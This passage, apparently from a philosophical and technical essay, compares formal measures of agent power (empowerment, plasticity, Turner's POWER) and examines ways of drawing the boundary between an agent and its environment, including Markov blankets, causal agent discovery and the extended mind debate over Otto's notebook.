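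Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how much a person's empowerment can differ from their ability to reach goals. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three steps, and a robot controls what the person's actions affect. Under one policy, the robot gives the person a board of seven switches and blocks all four goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight choices, or 3 bits. Three steps give 9 bits if the whole sequence of states counts and not just the last. Under the other policy, the robot freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the four goals. Only 13 sequences are then possible, or about 3.7 bits (log₂ 13), because the person reaches one of four goals at one of three steps or reaches none. A robot that tried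 to maximise the person's empowerment would provide the switches and block every goal.

This is an extreme case, constructed to make a point. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, and ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with goal attainment. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would be complete agreement. The simulation favoured agreement, because every outcome in it was something the person might want.

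The same paper describes an interface that produces the wrong result. The person has two goals, and pursuing either normally succeeds 90 percent of the time. If someone swaps the wiring of the two buttons, so that pursuing one goal brings about the other, the person never succeeds. Yet an observer who knows about the swap can still infer from the result which goal the person was pursuing, and learns 0.9 bits with or without the swap. The swap doesn't reduce empowerment either, because the person could still produce both results. A person intelligent enough to work out what had happened could press the other button and succeed as often as before.

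### Plasticity, the mirror image of empowerment

An agent that works out what has happened to its buttons is responding to what it observes. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure this capacity, which they call plasticity, with the same mathematics. Empowerment concerns the flow of information from actions to observations, and plasticity concerns the flow from observations *O* to actions *A*:

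plasticity = max *I*(*O* → *A*)

The arrow stands for directed information, which counts only the effect of earlier signals on later ones. The maximum is over a set of environments the agent might meet. An agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity. A driver who takes the tunnel when the radio reports an accident on the bridge has some plasticity.

An agent's observations are the environment's outputs, and its actions are the environment's inputs. The agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob, each of whom is the other's environment. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can place, so her empowerment rises. Bob's plasticity rises too, because her bets can influence him in more ways. The extra chips make Alice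 wealthier but don't make her a better player. If Bob ignored everything she did, her empowerment would be zero however many chips she had, because empowerment, like the eloquence on Hobbes's list, depends on somebody else's response.

The paper also proves that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period cannot add up to more than a limit set by the length of the period and the number of possible actions and observations. It illustrates this trade-off with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. The lever has more control over the light in each room along the row, until it controls the light completely in the last one. A light that is either on or off carries at most one bit at a time, so the more of that bit the mouse determines, the less it can learn from the light. An agent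 can still alternate between periods of learning and periods of control.

An agent needs plasticity to choose well when it doesn't know beforehand what it will face, so the measure captures something that empowerment leaves out. But it doesn't measure skill, since a driver who reads every road sign and always turns the wrong way has as much plasticity as one who always turns the right way. The definition also gives every agent a plasticity of zero in a fully deterministic environment, however well the agent plans.

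### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put goals back into the measure by averaging over many of them. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their model the environment is a set of states, and actions move the agent from one state to another. A goal is a reward function *R*, which gives each state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. *V\**(*s*) is the total discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect starting from state *s*. Then:

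POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals of [*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can't control. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, so the number doesn't grow without limit as the agent looks further ahead.

For example, suppose the reward of each state is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end collects the reward of that state forever, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can either stay or move to one other state and remain there, it will choose the better of the two, and its POWER is 2/3. With three such states to choose from, its POWER is 3/4. An option the agent can use only part of the time adds less. If it can visit the second state only on every other step, its POWER is about 0.58 when it cares about the distant future almost as much as the present.

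POWER therefore gives an answer for Russell's two artists who want both good pictures and riches, where Russell saw none, by assuming how likely each goal is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if the only goal considered is to sit in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. To avoid relying on one set of goals, they prove theorems about what happens when the rewards are rearranged among the states. A state that has all the options of another and some more has at least as much POWER under most such rearrangements.

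Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, call this kind of power "goal agnostic" and note that its probabilities are those of an observer who does not know what the agent wants. They distinguish it from "goal robust" power, the ability to reach one fixed goal when circumstances change. Of two travellers taking the bus to the airport, the one who could pay for a taxi if the bus broke down has more goal robust power. They distinguish both kinds from control over resources that matter to humanity, such as money, lithium or other people's labour. An American president controls many such resources and can easily get a good meal, but would find it hard to play professional baseball or avoid the press, so the same office can rank high or low depending on which goals an observer includes.

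Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one example, the result keeps alternating between odd and even numbers of steps. In another, two starting points have equal empowerment for every number of steps, but only one lets the agent secure an early reward and a late reward independently, and POWER ranks that one higher.

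Having more POWER doesn't mean being better placed for most goals, because an average can hide a longer route to some outcomes. The same paper describes a fork where one branch leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the branch with less POWER is the best choice for two thirds of the goals.

Like empowerment, POWER does not measure how well an agent chooses, because it assumes every agent chooses perfectly. The POWER paper acknowledges that this can give odd results. One possible policy is to buy whichever lottery ticket will turn out to win, yet few people would say an ordinary buyer can win at will.

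### Policy and position

An agent's expected success, *V*(π, *s*), depends on both its policy π and its position *s*. Optimization power measures the actual outcome of one pairing of policy and position, including the effect of luck. POWER replaces π with the best possible policy, so it depends only on the position.

A simple example shows how policy and position interact. Suppose an agent has to take one of several options, whose values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. With one option, any agent can expect 0.5. With three, an agent that picks at random can still expect 0.5, because each option is worth that much on average, but an agent that always recognises the best one can expect 0.75. This is because the best of three is below some number *x* only if all three are, which has probability *x*³, and a value with that distribution averages 0.75.

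| | One option | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Random chooser expects | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Perfect chooser expects | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| POWER of the position | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Empowerment in the position | 0 bits | 1.58 bits |

The gain of 0.25 appears only when an agent has both more than one option and skill in choosing between them. POWER and empowerment are the same for both choosers, so neither measure could show that one of them is more intelligent.

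With *k* options, the perfect chooser expects *k*/(*k* + 1). A second option adds 0.17 to this, but a tenth adds less than 0.01. The advantage of perfect over random choice grows with the number of options, from zero with one option to 0.4 with nine. An agent with many options therefore has more to gain from better judgement than from another option, while an agent with only one needs a second before judgement can help it. Extra options harm an agent that reliably picks the worst, which expects 0.5 from one option but only 0.25 from three.

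Money often buys better options as well as more of them. The example leaves out this important effect because all its options are equally good on average. If every option were worth between 0.5 and 1, the random chooser would get 0.75 on average without any skill, just as a rich person with poor judgment can still eat well.

The example also assumes that the agent knows its options, but finding them is part of intelligence. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues drop this assumption by replacing the perfect policy with the best one the agent knows. They describe an environment with two junctions. The left one leads to two destinations that any exploring agent soon finds. The right one leads to three, but two of these each require one exact action out of a number with ten billion zeros. If the destinations have random values as before, an agent with the perfect policy expects 2/3 from the left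 junction and 3/4 from the right. An agent that hasn't found the two hidden actions also expects 2/3 from the left, but only 1/2 from the right, so which junction gives more power depends on which actions the agent knows.

Before the choice of junction, an agent that acts at random expects 1/2. One that knows the three easy destinations expects 3/4, and one that knows all five expects 5/6. The environment is the same for all three agents, so the difference comes entirely from their policies. According to the appendix, agents with limited abilities gain power both by improving their policies and by moving to better positions.

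The measure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare with empowerment also depends on a person's actual behaviour. It uses the probability that the person would attain each goal if they pursued it in their usual way. The simplest version is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of these probabilities, so four goals that the person is certain to attain give 2 bits. Halving every probability reduces the result to 1 bit, whether the cause is the person's clumsiness or obstacles that face a perfectly skilled person. Using actual behaviour makes the measure more realistic, but it again mixes policy and position.

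Levinstein and Rushing point out that a car, like the bicycle that illustrated Sen's conversion factors, is worth more to someone who can use it. A ranking of positions that assumes perfect agents can therefore mislead when applied to ordinary people. The danger is smaller for nearly perfect agents. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that if one action leads to sufficiently more POWER than another when agents choose perfectly, it also leads to more for agents whose policies are only slightly worse than optimal.

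## Drawing the line between agent and environment

To split an agent's success between its policy and its position, we have to decide which parts of the situation belong to the agent. If we count the whole body of the friend who drives to the airport as the agent, a sprained wrist makes the agent a worse driver. If we count only the part of his brain that plans and decides, the wrist is part of the agent's starting position, like a flat tyre. His chance of reaching the terminal is the same either way, but the share of it we attribute to the agent changes.

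Four tests can be used to draw the boundary. Under the transplant test, the agent is whatever stays the same when the environment changes. Under the control rule, only what the agent can change at will is internal. Statistical separation puts the boundary at a layer of states that screens off the inside from the outside. The causal test identifies the agent as the system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. The friend's bank balance, muscles and memory are useful test cases. Most people would put the balance outside him and the memory inside, but could argue either way about the muscles.

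### The transplant test

The test proposed under Yudkowsky's post counts whatever the intact agent takes into a new environment as internal. If the friend moves to a country with no links to his bank, his muscles and memories go with him, so they are internal, but he can't spend his balance there, so it is external.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic properties. A property is intrinsic if a perfect duplicate of its owner would also have it, whatever the duplicate's surroundings. A duplicate of the friend on an empty planet would have his mass but not his nationality.

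Kadri Vihvelin, who writes on free will, distinguishes narrow abilities from wide ones. Clarke, in *Free Will and Abilities to Act*, explains that a narrow ability is "what it takes" to do something, meaning the skill and the physical and psychological capacity to use it. A wide ability also requires the means and the opportunity, with nothing external in the way. A guitarist whose only guitar is behind a closet door that nobody can open keeps her narrow ability to play but lacks the wide one. She also lacks the wide ability if a bully will tackle her when she reaches for the guitar. If she breaks her fingers, she loses the narrow ability too. Vihvelin holds that two people who are intrinsic duplicates, under the same laws of nature, have exactly the same narrow abilities.

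Wealth adds to a person's wide abilities, which are close to what Morriss called ableness. Narrow abilities include intelligence, but also physical abilities such as strength and the use of one's fingers. Vihvelin points out that a pianist with broken fingers has not forgotten how to play, so she keeps her skill but loses her narrow ability. Anyone comparing minds wants to know about the skill, but the transplant test can't separate it from the fingers because both move with her.

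The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a related distinction between specific and general abilities. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve, while an equally trained player miles from any court has only the general ability. John Maier proposes that having a general ability means having the specific ability in a certain range of circumstances, rather than that the specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. If he is right, we have to say which circumstances count before we can say what a player is able to do. Simon Kittle similarly argues in *Abilities to do otherwise* that the definition of an ability has to include a set of circumstances, and he uses this against Vihvelin's account of free will.

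Kittle also points out in *On General and Non-General Abilities* that "general" has two meanings. An ability may be general because a person keeps it even when she has no opportunity to use it, or because she could use it in a wide range of circumstances. A player who can serve only in light wind on a well-kept court still has that ability at home in bed, but she can use it only in a narrow range of circumstances.

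Local knowledge, such as the friend's memory of the streets, is general in the sense that he keeps it even when he has no opportunity to use it, but it helps in very few places. Suppose it saves him 20 minutes on a drive across his home city. If he were equally likely to find himself in any of ten cities and knew only that one, it would save him two minutes on average. His ability to learn a new street plan would help in all ten. If "what stays constant" in the transplant test means what the agent still has, both the knowledge and the learning ability count as internal. If it means what the agent can still do, the knowledge should be grouped with Smith's silver, whose purchasing power depended on the place.

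A key raises the same problem. Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, and one of her examples is a key's power to open a particular door. If a locksmith changes the lock, the key loses this power though nobody has touched it. Seungbae Park rejects her definition and her examples, and other philosophers, including David Lewis, have held that all dispositions are intrinsic. A defender of Lewis's view could say that the key can still open any lock of the old shape, and that only the door has changed. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* takes up C. B. Martin's observation that dispositions can come in pairs, where two things respond to each other's presence and jointly produce one result. This describes a key and a lock well, and also the village idiot's password to an abandoned bank account. He takes the password everywhere, but its power to release money depends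 equally on the bank's computer.

A more basic problem with the transplant test is that "leaving the agent intact" already assumes a boundary. Suppose an experimenter moves a diver from the sea floor to a mountain lake. If the agent is the diver's body, the air tank stays behind, and the ability to breathe under water is external. If the agent includes her equipment, the tank comes too and the ability is internal. The test gives no reason to prefer either choice, and someone who accepts the parity principle, on which a notebook that functions as memory counts as memory, would move her notebook as well. Drawing the boundary at the skin doesn't remove the problem. A person on the moon without air soon dies, so the experimenter has to supply air to keep her intact, and must then decide whether the air is part of her or part of every environment that the test allows.

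Formal models also draw the boundary before the test begins. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) points out that defining intelligence as success in an environment assumes that the agent is clearly distinct from its environment. The boundary also fixes how the two can interact. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023), an interface is a pair of finite sets, one of actions and one of observations, and an agent can interact with any environment that has the same interface. A program whose only actions are chess moves can therefore play chess against any opponent, but it can't attempt a crossword. Somebody would have to change its interface first, and it would then be unclear whether it was still the same agent.

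Once the boundary is drawn, the transplant test is still a good way to catch mistakes, such as Hobbes counting nobility among the natural powers.

### The control rule

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto draw the boundary at the limit of the agent's control. Anything that the agent cannot set to whatever value it chooses belongs to its environment. A program that runs a robot arm can choose the voltage it applies to each motor, but not the arm's next position, which also depends on the load, the friction and where the arm was before. Sutton and Barto therefore place a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors in the agent's environment, and do the same with a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs.

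They also place the reward outside the agent, even when a part of the agent's own body computes it, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could set its own reward would have nothing left to achieve. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, "not of its knowledge", so something the agent fully understands can still be outside it. For example, people may understand exactly how a Rubik's cube turns and still be unable to solve it.

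By this rule the friend's bank balance is external, since he can't raise it just by deciding to. His purchases are partly external too, because he controls only the orders he places. *Agents and Environments*, part of an online AI textbook, distinguishes an agent's command to buy something from the purchase itself. An agent may order 12 rolls of paper at $2.10 and not get them, because the message fails, the shop has run out or the price has changed.

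Memory is harder to place. A computer program may be able to overwrite any part of its storage, but a person can't forget a tune at will or recall every name she once knew. Sutton and Barto call the information on which an agent bases its choice the "state", which can include memories and even the feeling of surprise. In their diagram, the agent receives the state from its environment, so most of a person's memory would lie outside the part of her that chooses.

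Strictly applied, the rule excludes too much. A chess player can't decide to see a winning move that she has overlooked, so she has no more arbitrary control over her skill than over her height. If skill is part of the environment, nothing left in the agent could make one player better than another, and we can't use the rule to compare their intelligence. Sutton and Barto do not face this difficulty, because they start with a learning algorithm and use the rule to decide what else to include. They also say that in practice the boundary follows from the choice of states, actions and rewards. In one exercise, they define a driver's actions as muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the turning force of the tyres on the road, or choices of where to go, and ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these definitions.

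If we relaxed the rule and counted everything the agent can affect as internal, the boundary would keep moving. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines an agent as controlling an object in a given situation if the object's next state depends on the agent's action. One can test this by having the agent try every available action with some probability and checking whether the object's behaviour varies with the action. A robot arm would control a cup only when it was close enough to push it, so the cup would become part of the agent when the arm came within reach and stop being part of it when the arm moved away.

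Learning can also move the boundary. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations may change as an agent gains control and understanding. A learner driver has to attend to the clutch and the gear lever separately, while an experienced driver just changes gear. If reliable control makes something internal, practice has made the clutch and gear lever part of the driver. Money could extend an agent in the same way, since a rich man whose staff always carry out his orders controls his dinner about as reliably as he controls his hands. Sutton and Barto's requirement of absolute control places the staff outside the agent, because they may resign, but it also places the man's hands outside.

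### Statistical separation

Another approach looks at which states carry information about which others. It uses the Markov blanket, an idea that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for reasoning about probabilities. The Markov blanket of a set of variables is the smallest group of other variables that screens the set off from everything else. Anyone who knows the values in the blanket learns nothing more about the inside from the outside. If μ stands for the internal states, η for the external states and *b* for the blanket, then

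*p*(μ, η | *b*) = *p*(μ | *b*) × *p*(η | *b*)

Pearl worked with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. In such a diagram, the blanket of a variable *x* consists of its direct causes (its parents), its direct effects (its children) and the other direct causes of those effects (its co-parents):

mb(*x*) = pa(*x*) ∪ ch(*x*) ∪ copa(*x*)

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains this using a burglar alarm. A burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge sets off the alarm. Two neighbours have promised to phone the owner if they hear it. The Markov blanket of the movement consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge. Someone who knows the state of all four learns nothing more about the movement from the phone calls.

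The surge is in the blanket because it could also explain the alarm. Suppose that movement and a surge each occur on one night in ten, independently of each other, and that the alarm rings exactly when at least one of them occurs. If the alarm rings, the probability of movement is 0.1 ÷ 0.19, or about 53 percent. If the owner then learns that there was a surge, the probability falls back to 10 percent, and if she learns that there was none, it rises to 100 percent.

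The neuroscientist Karl Friston applied blankets to living things as part of his free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how organisms persist. He divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the world affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the world. If the friend's brain is the inside, his eyes and ears supply the sensory states and his muscles supply the active ones, so his muscles are part of the boundary. His bank balance is outside, because it affects his brain only through what he sees and hears.

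His memory is inside his brain, but it is a problem for the formula. He saw a bridge last year, so his memory of it depends on the real bridge. Someone who knew only what his eyes and muscles are doing now could still learn something about his memories by looking at the bridge. To screen off the memory, the blanket would have to include what he saw in the past.

Friston tested the idea in 2013 on a simulated "primordial soup" of particles that affected each other only at short range. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, he recorded which particles had an electrochemical effect on which others, chose the eight most densely connected ones as the internal states, and calculated their blanket. The particles in the blanket surrounded the eight like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues do not find this surprising, since the particles were dense and mostly affected their neighbours. They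 add that Friston's record left out the Newtonian forces in the simulation, and that a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a very different record.

Their main objection is that Friston and his followers treat a feature of a model as a physical border. Pearl's blankets belong to a diagram of probabilities, just as contour lines belong to a map and not to the land. Showing that a blanket marks the real edge of an organism requires further philosophical premises about how the diagram relates to the world, and these premises do not follow from the success of the mathematics.

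The knee-jerk reflex shows how a blanket may differ from the edge of a body. When a doctor strikes the tendon with a hammer, neurons in the patient's spine make the leg kick. The patient can also kick on purpose by sending a command from the brain to the same neurons. In a simple diagram, the hammer and the command are both direct causes of what the spinal neurons do. If the command is the internal state, the hammer is a co-parent and therefore part of the patient's blanket. The blanket would still include something outside the body if the spinal neurons were internal too, because somebody else might kick the leg, and that kick would be in the blanket as another cause of the leg's movement.

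A more detailed diagram would put the tendon and a sensory nerve between the hammer and the neurons, which would take the hammer out of the Markov blanket. The modeller could keep adding causes closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse, and nothing in that series singles out the edge of the body. The blanket's position therefore depends on how much detail the modeller includes. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that blankets cannot locate an agent's boundary objectively.

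Other researchers disagree about how much of the method this leaves intact. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about reality from a mere tool, but think that a sharp distinction between the two readings hides a continuum. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, is more pessimistic and argues that neither Pearl's blankets nor Friston's are the right tool for deciding whether the mind extends beyond the head.

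Separating intelligence from wealth may not require a Markov blanket that exists in nature. An analyst who has already decided that the agent is a brain can use a blanket to work out which facts about the world can affect the brain's next decision, and by what route. But if she draws the blanket around a whole firm, the cash in the firm's safe becomes internal, and the formula gives her no reason to choose the brain instead.

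### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its prices, so it counts as an agent. The person with the swapped buttons would also count if she adapted to the swap.

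The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left 10 percent. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Choosing left gives 0.30. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way. In either case, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that switches to left is responding to the consequences of its actions, so it counts as an agent under the test.

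Moving the cheese for a single trial proves nothing, because the mouse can't know that the cheese has moved. The experimenter has to keep the new arrangement for many trials and record the mouse's choices after it has finished learning.

Two more experiments separate the mouse's decision from its goal. In the first, the experimenter makes the cheese appear at random, regardless of which square the mouse is in. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. In the second, the experimenter stops the mouse's choice from affecting where it ends up. If the mouse also stops adjusting to the location of the cheese, it made its earlier adjustments for the sake of their results.

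One can extend the test from whole systems to their parts by asking which part adapts. If a shop doubles its prices, the friend may buy less, but a payment of £50 still lowers his balance by £50. The balance doesn't adapt, so it is external. His muscles respond to a nerve signal in the same way whether or not the movement gets him what he wants, so they are also outside the part that decides. But at least the part of a mouse's memory that it learns from is internal, because a mouse that couldn't remember earlier trials would never discover that the cheese had moved, and would fail the test.

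van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, give memory a category of its own. In their account, three things shape what an agent can do: its accessible history (what it has learned and achieved), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it is able to act) and its external environment. They accept that these sometimes overlap. The friend's knowledge of the streets belongs to his history, and depends on both his capacity to learn and the city he learned in.

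The causal test can also put the boundary in unexpected places. If an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it fails the test. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually can't adapt and so is not an agent by itself. This boundary suits their purpose of finding out where goal-directed behaviour comes from, but it is less useful for comparing abilities, because a chess program that has stopped learning may still choose better moves than any human opponent.

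Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies the decisions and goals correctly, but only under strong assumptions. The agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to impose any relation between the variables and make the agents aware of it. Someone also has to choose the variables, and if the model leaves out both the cheese and the mouse's position, it contains nothing for the mouse's decision to respond to. The assumption of optimal choice is a particular problem for measuring intelligence, because a system that does not adapt may not be an agent, or it may be an agent that is too slow to notice the change or work out how to respond.

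### The verdicts

If the agent is one person, a bank balance is external under all four tests, so the choice of test matters little when comparing a rich person with a clever one. It matters much more when comparing a strong person with a clever one, because strength belongs to the agent under the transplant test but to the environment under the control rule.

| Test | Bank balance | Muscles | Memory | Main weakness |
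|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant, with the body as the agent | Outside | Inside | Inside, though local knowledge loses its use | "Intact" already assumes a boundary |
| Control | Outside | Outside | Mostly outside for a person; inside for a program that can rewrite it | Strictly applied, it excludes skill as well |
| Statistical separation, with the brain as the inside | Outside | On the boundary | Inside, if the blanket includes past observations | The result depends on the model |
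| Causal response | Outside | Outside | Inside, as far as the agent learns from it | A poor chooser can look like no agent at all |

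## Hard cases: notebooks, drugs, hired experts and rented computers

Most ways of drawing the boundary between an agent and its resources place memory inside the agent and money outside. Many of the things people think with fall in between. A diary stores memories outside the body, and a consultant's advice comes from someone else's mind. Whether such things count as part of a person can considerably change an estimate of her intelligence, because people usually plan better with their notes, medicine and software than without them.

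### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for counting some external things as part of the mind comes from the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*. They start with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into slots. A quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the player's head and about 300 with a button, including 200 to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, and not just to move it into position. If a player had a brain implant that turned the shapes as fast as the button does, Clark and Chalmers think its work would clearly count as thinking, and they see no difference between the implant and the button except location. Their *parity principle* holds that a process that would count as part of thinking if it happened in the head also counts when it happens outside.

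Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory, and Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook. A twin of Otto who had written "51st Street" by mistake would go to the wrong place, although the two men are identical from the skin inwards.

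Several features support this conclusion. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get information from it, and he automatically trusts what he reads. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last feature is necessary, since people may acquire ordinary beliefs without noticing.

Clark and Chalmers think what matters is whether a thing is generally there when its user needs it. They reject what they call the Naked Mind, the view that real thinking is only what a person can bring to any task, wherever she is. This view amounts to the transplant test applied to thought. They grant that the brain and body form a portable package that is interesting in its own right. But an engineer who always has a slide rule on his belt also brings it to every task, and brains stop working properly during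 sleep and drunkenness.

### Coupled to a mind or part of one

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* by joking that, on Clark's view, a pencil thought that two and two make four because it was coupled to a mathematician. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. Two things can affect each other constantly without either being part of the other. The nerves leading into a muscle make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Similarly, Otto's constant use of his notebook does not by itself make the notebook part of his memory.

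Adams and Aizawa think that a process must meet two requirements to count as thinking. The first is "non-derived content", which is meaning that does not come from convention. People cannot decide by agreement what a pattern of firing neurons means, but the ink in Otto's notebook gets its meaning from the conventions of English. The second requirement concerns how the process works. Human memory follows psychological laws, while DVD players, cameras and radios process information in ways that differ from the brain's and from each other's. Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could extend beyond the brain, but they think the evidence shows that human minds do not.

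Clark replies in the same volume that he never supposed the pencil could think. A single neuron in the visual cortex can't think either, but it is part of a system that can. He also imagines Martians who store images of pages they have seen and later read them in their heads. Those images consist of conventional writing, as Otto's notes do, but most people would call the store a memory. *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* (Piredda, 2017) also defends the extended mind against both of Adams and Aizawa's criticisms. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* cites Wilson and Clark's view that the contributions of brains and tools can differ greatly in kind and still work as one process.

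Clark's reply answers the joke, but heavy use alone is a poor reason to call something part of a person. For example, a rich man may depend on his chauffeur's eyesight every day, but that does not make it part of him.

### A more cautious account, and a more extravagant one

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, argues that a less radical theory, which he calls embedded cognition, explains the same facts. On this theory, people's thinking depends heavily on their surroundings, but the surroundings stay outside the mind. For example, a man in a room with only his best friend can find her by looking for the only other living thing there, so he doesn't need a detailed mental picture of the room. Rupert adds that a historian has to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand the invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion. If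 the two theories explain thinking equally well, he prefers the one that requires less revision of existing ideas.

Clark and Chalmers think their theory explains Otto more simply. We explain Inga's walk by what she wants and believes, without mentioning her memory, and they say we should explain Otto's walk the same way. This works well as long as Otto has the notebook. But if he leaves it on a bus, we can't explain why he is lost without mentioning it. Rupert's theory is therefore more convenient for predicting what happens when someone loses or gains a possession, which is usually what someone separating ability from wealth wants to know.

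Rupert also argues that the conditions of constant use, easy access and trust are too easy to satisfy. Anyone with a telephone can ring directory assistance, and callers trust the operator. By those conditions, Otto would believe the correct number of every person listed, which is absurd. Requiring past acceptance solves this problem, because Otto has never considered most of those numbers. But it also gives a special role to an event in Otto's own consciousness, and the extended mind thesis was meant to show that the edge of the organism has no special status.

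Mark Sprevak drew a more drastic conclusion. Clark and Chalmers rely on a form of functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a memory because of what it does, whatever it is made of. Sprevak argues that functionalism does imply that minds extend into the world, but so far that functionalism itself becomes implausible. On his account, no stable theory can count Otto's notebook as part of his mind without extending the mind much further. Wadham, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, criticises both arguments and denies that the version of functionalism Clark uses implies an extended mind at all.

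Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but most practical cases can be decided without settling it. A thing has a better claim to be internal if it is reliable and fast, works closely with the rest of the person's thinking and has no goals of its own. It looks more like wealth if its user could sell it, somebody could take it away, or it has a market price. These features often conflict, so it is useful to compare what the user would be unable to do without the thing with what the best-placed new owner could do with it. When a banknote changes hands, the new owner gains about as much as the old one loses. If someone steals Otto's notebook, Otto loses much of his memory, but the thief gains only a few addresses. A violin may be useless to the thief who steals it, but it is still wealth because another violinist could play it as well as its owner did.

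### Food and drugs

Suppose a woman's thyroid gland has stopped working. She thinks normally if she takes a hormone tablet every day, but her thinking slows if she goes without for long. Other people's glands make the same hormone, and nobody calls a gland wealth. The tablets are also dependable, act inside her body and have no goals. But they resemble wealth in that she has to buy them, somebody could withhold them, and they would work as well for another patient with the same condition.

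"The Extended Mind" gives little help here, because a tablet contains no information for her to consult or trust. Adams and Aizawa's distinction is more useful, because the hormone keeps her brain working without being a step in her reasoning. The tablets in her cupboard are therefore part of her wealth, but the thinking she does after taking one is her own. Her intelligence is the ability she has on her normal dose. She would lose some of it without the tablets, just as anyone would lose some without food.

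If a student takes a stimulant before a single exam, the thinking in the exam hall is still hers, but her score is a bad guide to her ordinary work, which she does without the drug. If she took it every working day for years and could count on getting more, the score with the drug would be the better guide. Whether the drug's effect should count in an estimate of someone's intelligence therefore depends on how regular the supply is.

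### Notebooks and passwords

When we ask how Otto manages his daily life, his notebook belongs inside the boundary because he always has it with him, built it up himself, and gets more use from it than anyone else could. A new notebook from the same shop is wealth, since anyone could buy it and write in it. A guidebook that a tourist opens once is also external, and Clark and Chalmers agree that consulting it once would hardly give the tourist a standing belief. They leave some cases undecided, such as a personal organiser whose owner often answers questions without looking at it.

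The notebook's main weakness is that other people can get at it. If someone secretly changed "53rd" to "51st", Otto would follow the new address as confidently as the old one. Clark and Chalmers raise this case without settling it. A surgeon could in principle alter Inga's memory too, but a notebook is much easier to alter.

Even if the notebook counts as part of Otto, it adds more to his knowledge than to his intelligence. It gives him the address, but he still has to work out how to get there. Pen and paper can do more than store facts. In long multiplication, a person writes down intermediate results and uses them in the next step, so the paper is part of how she finds the answer.

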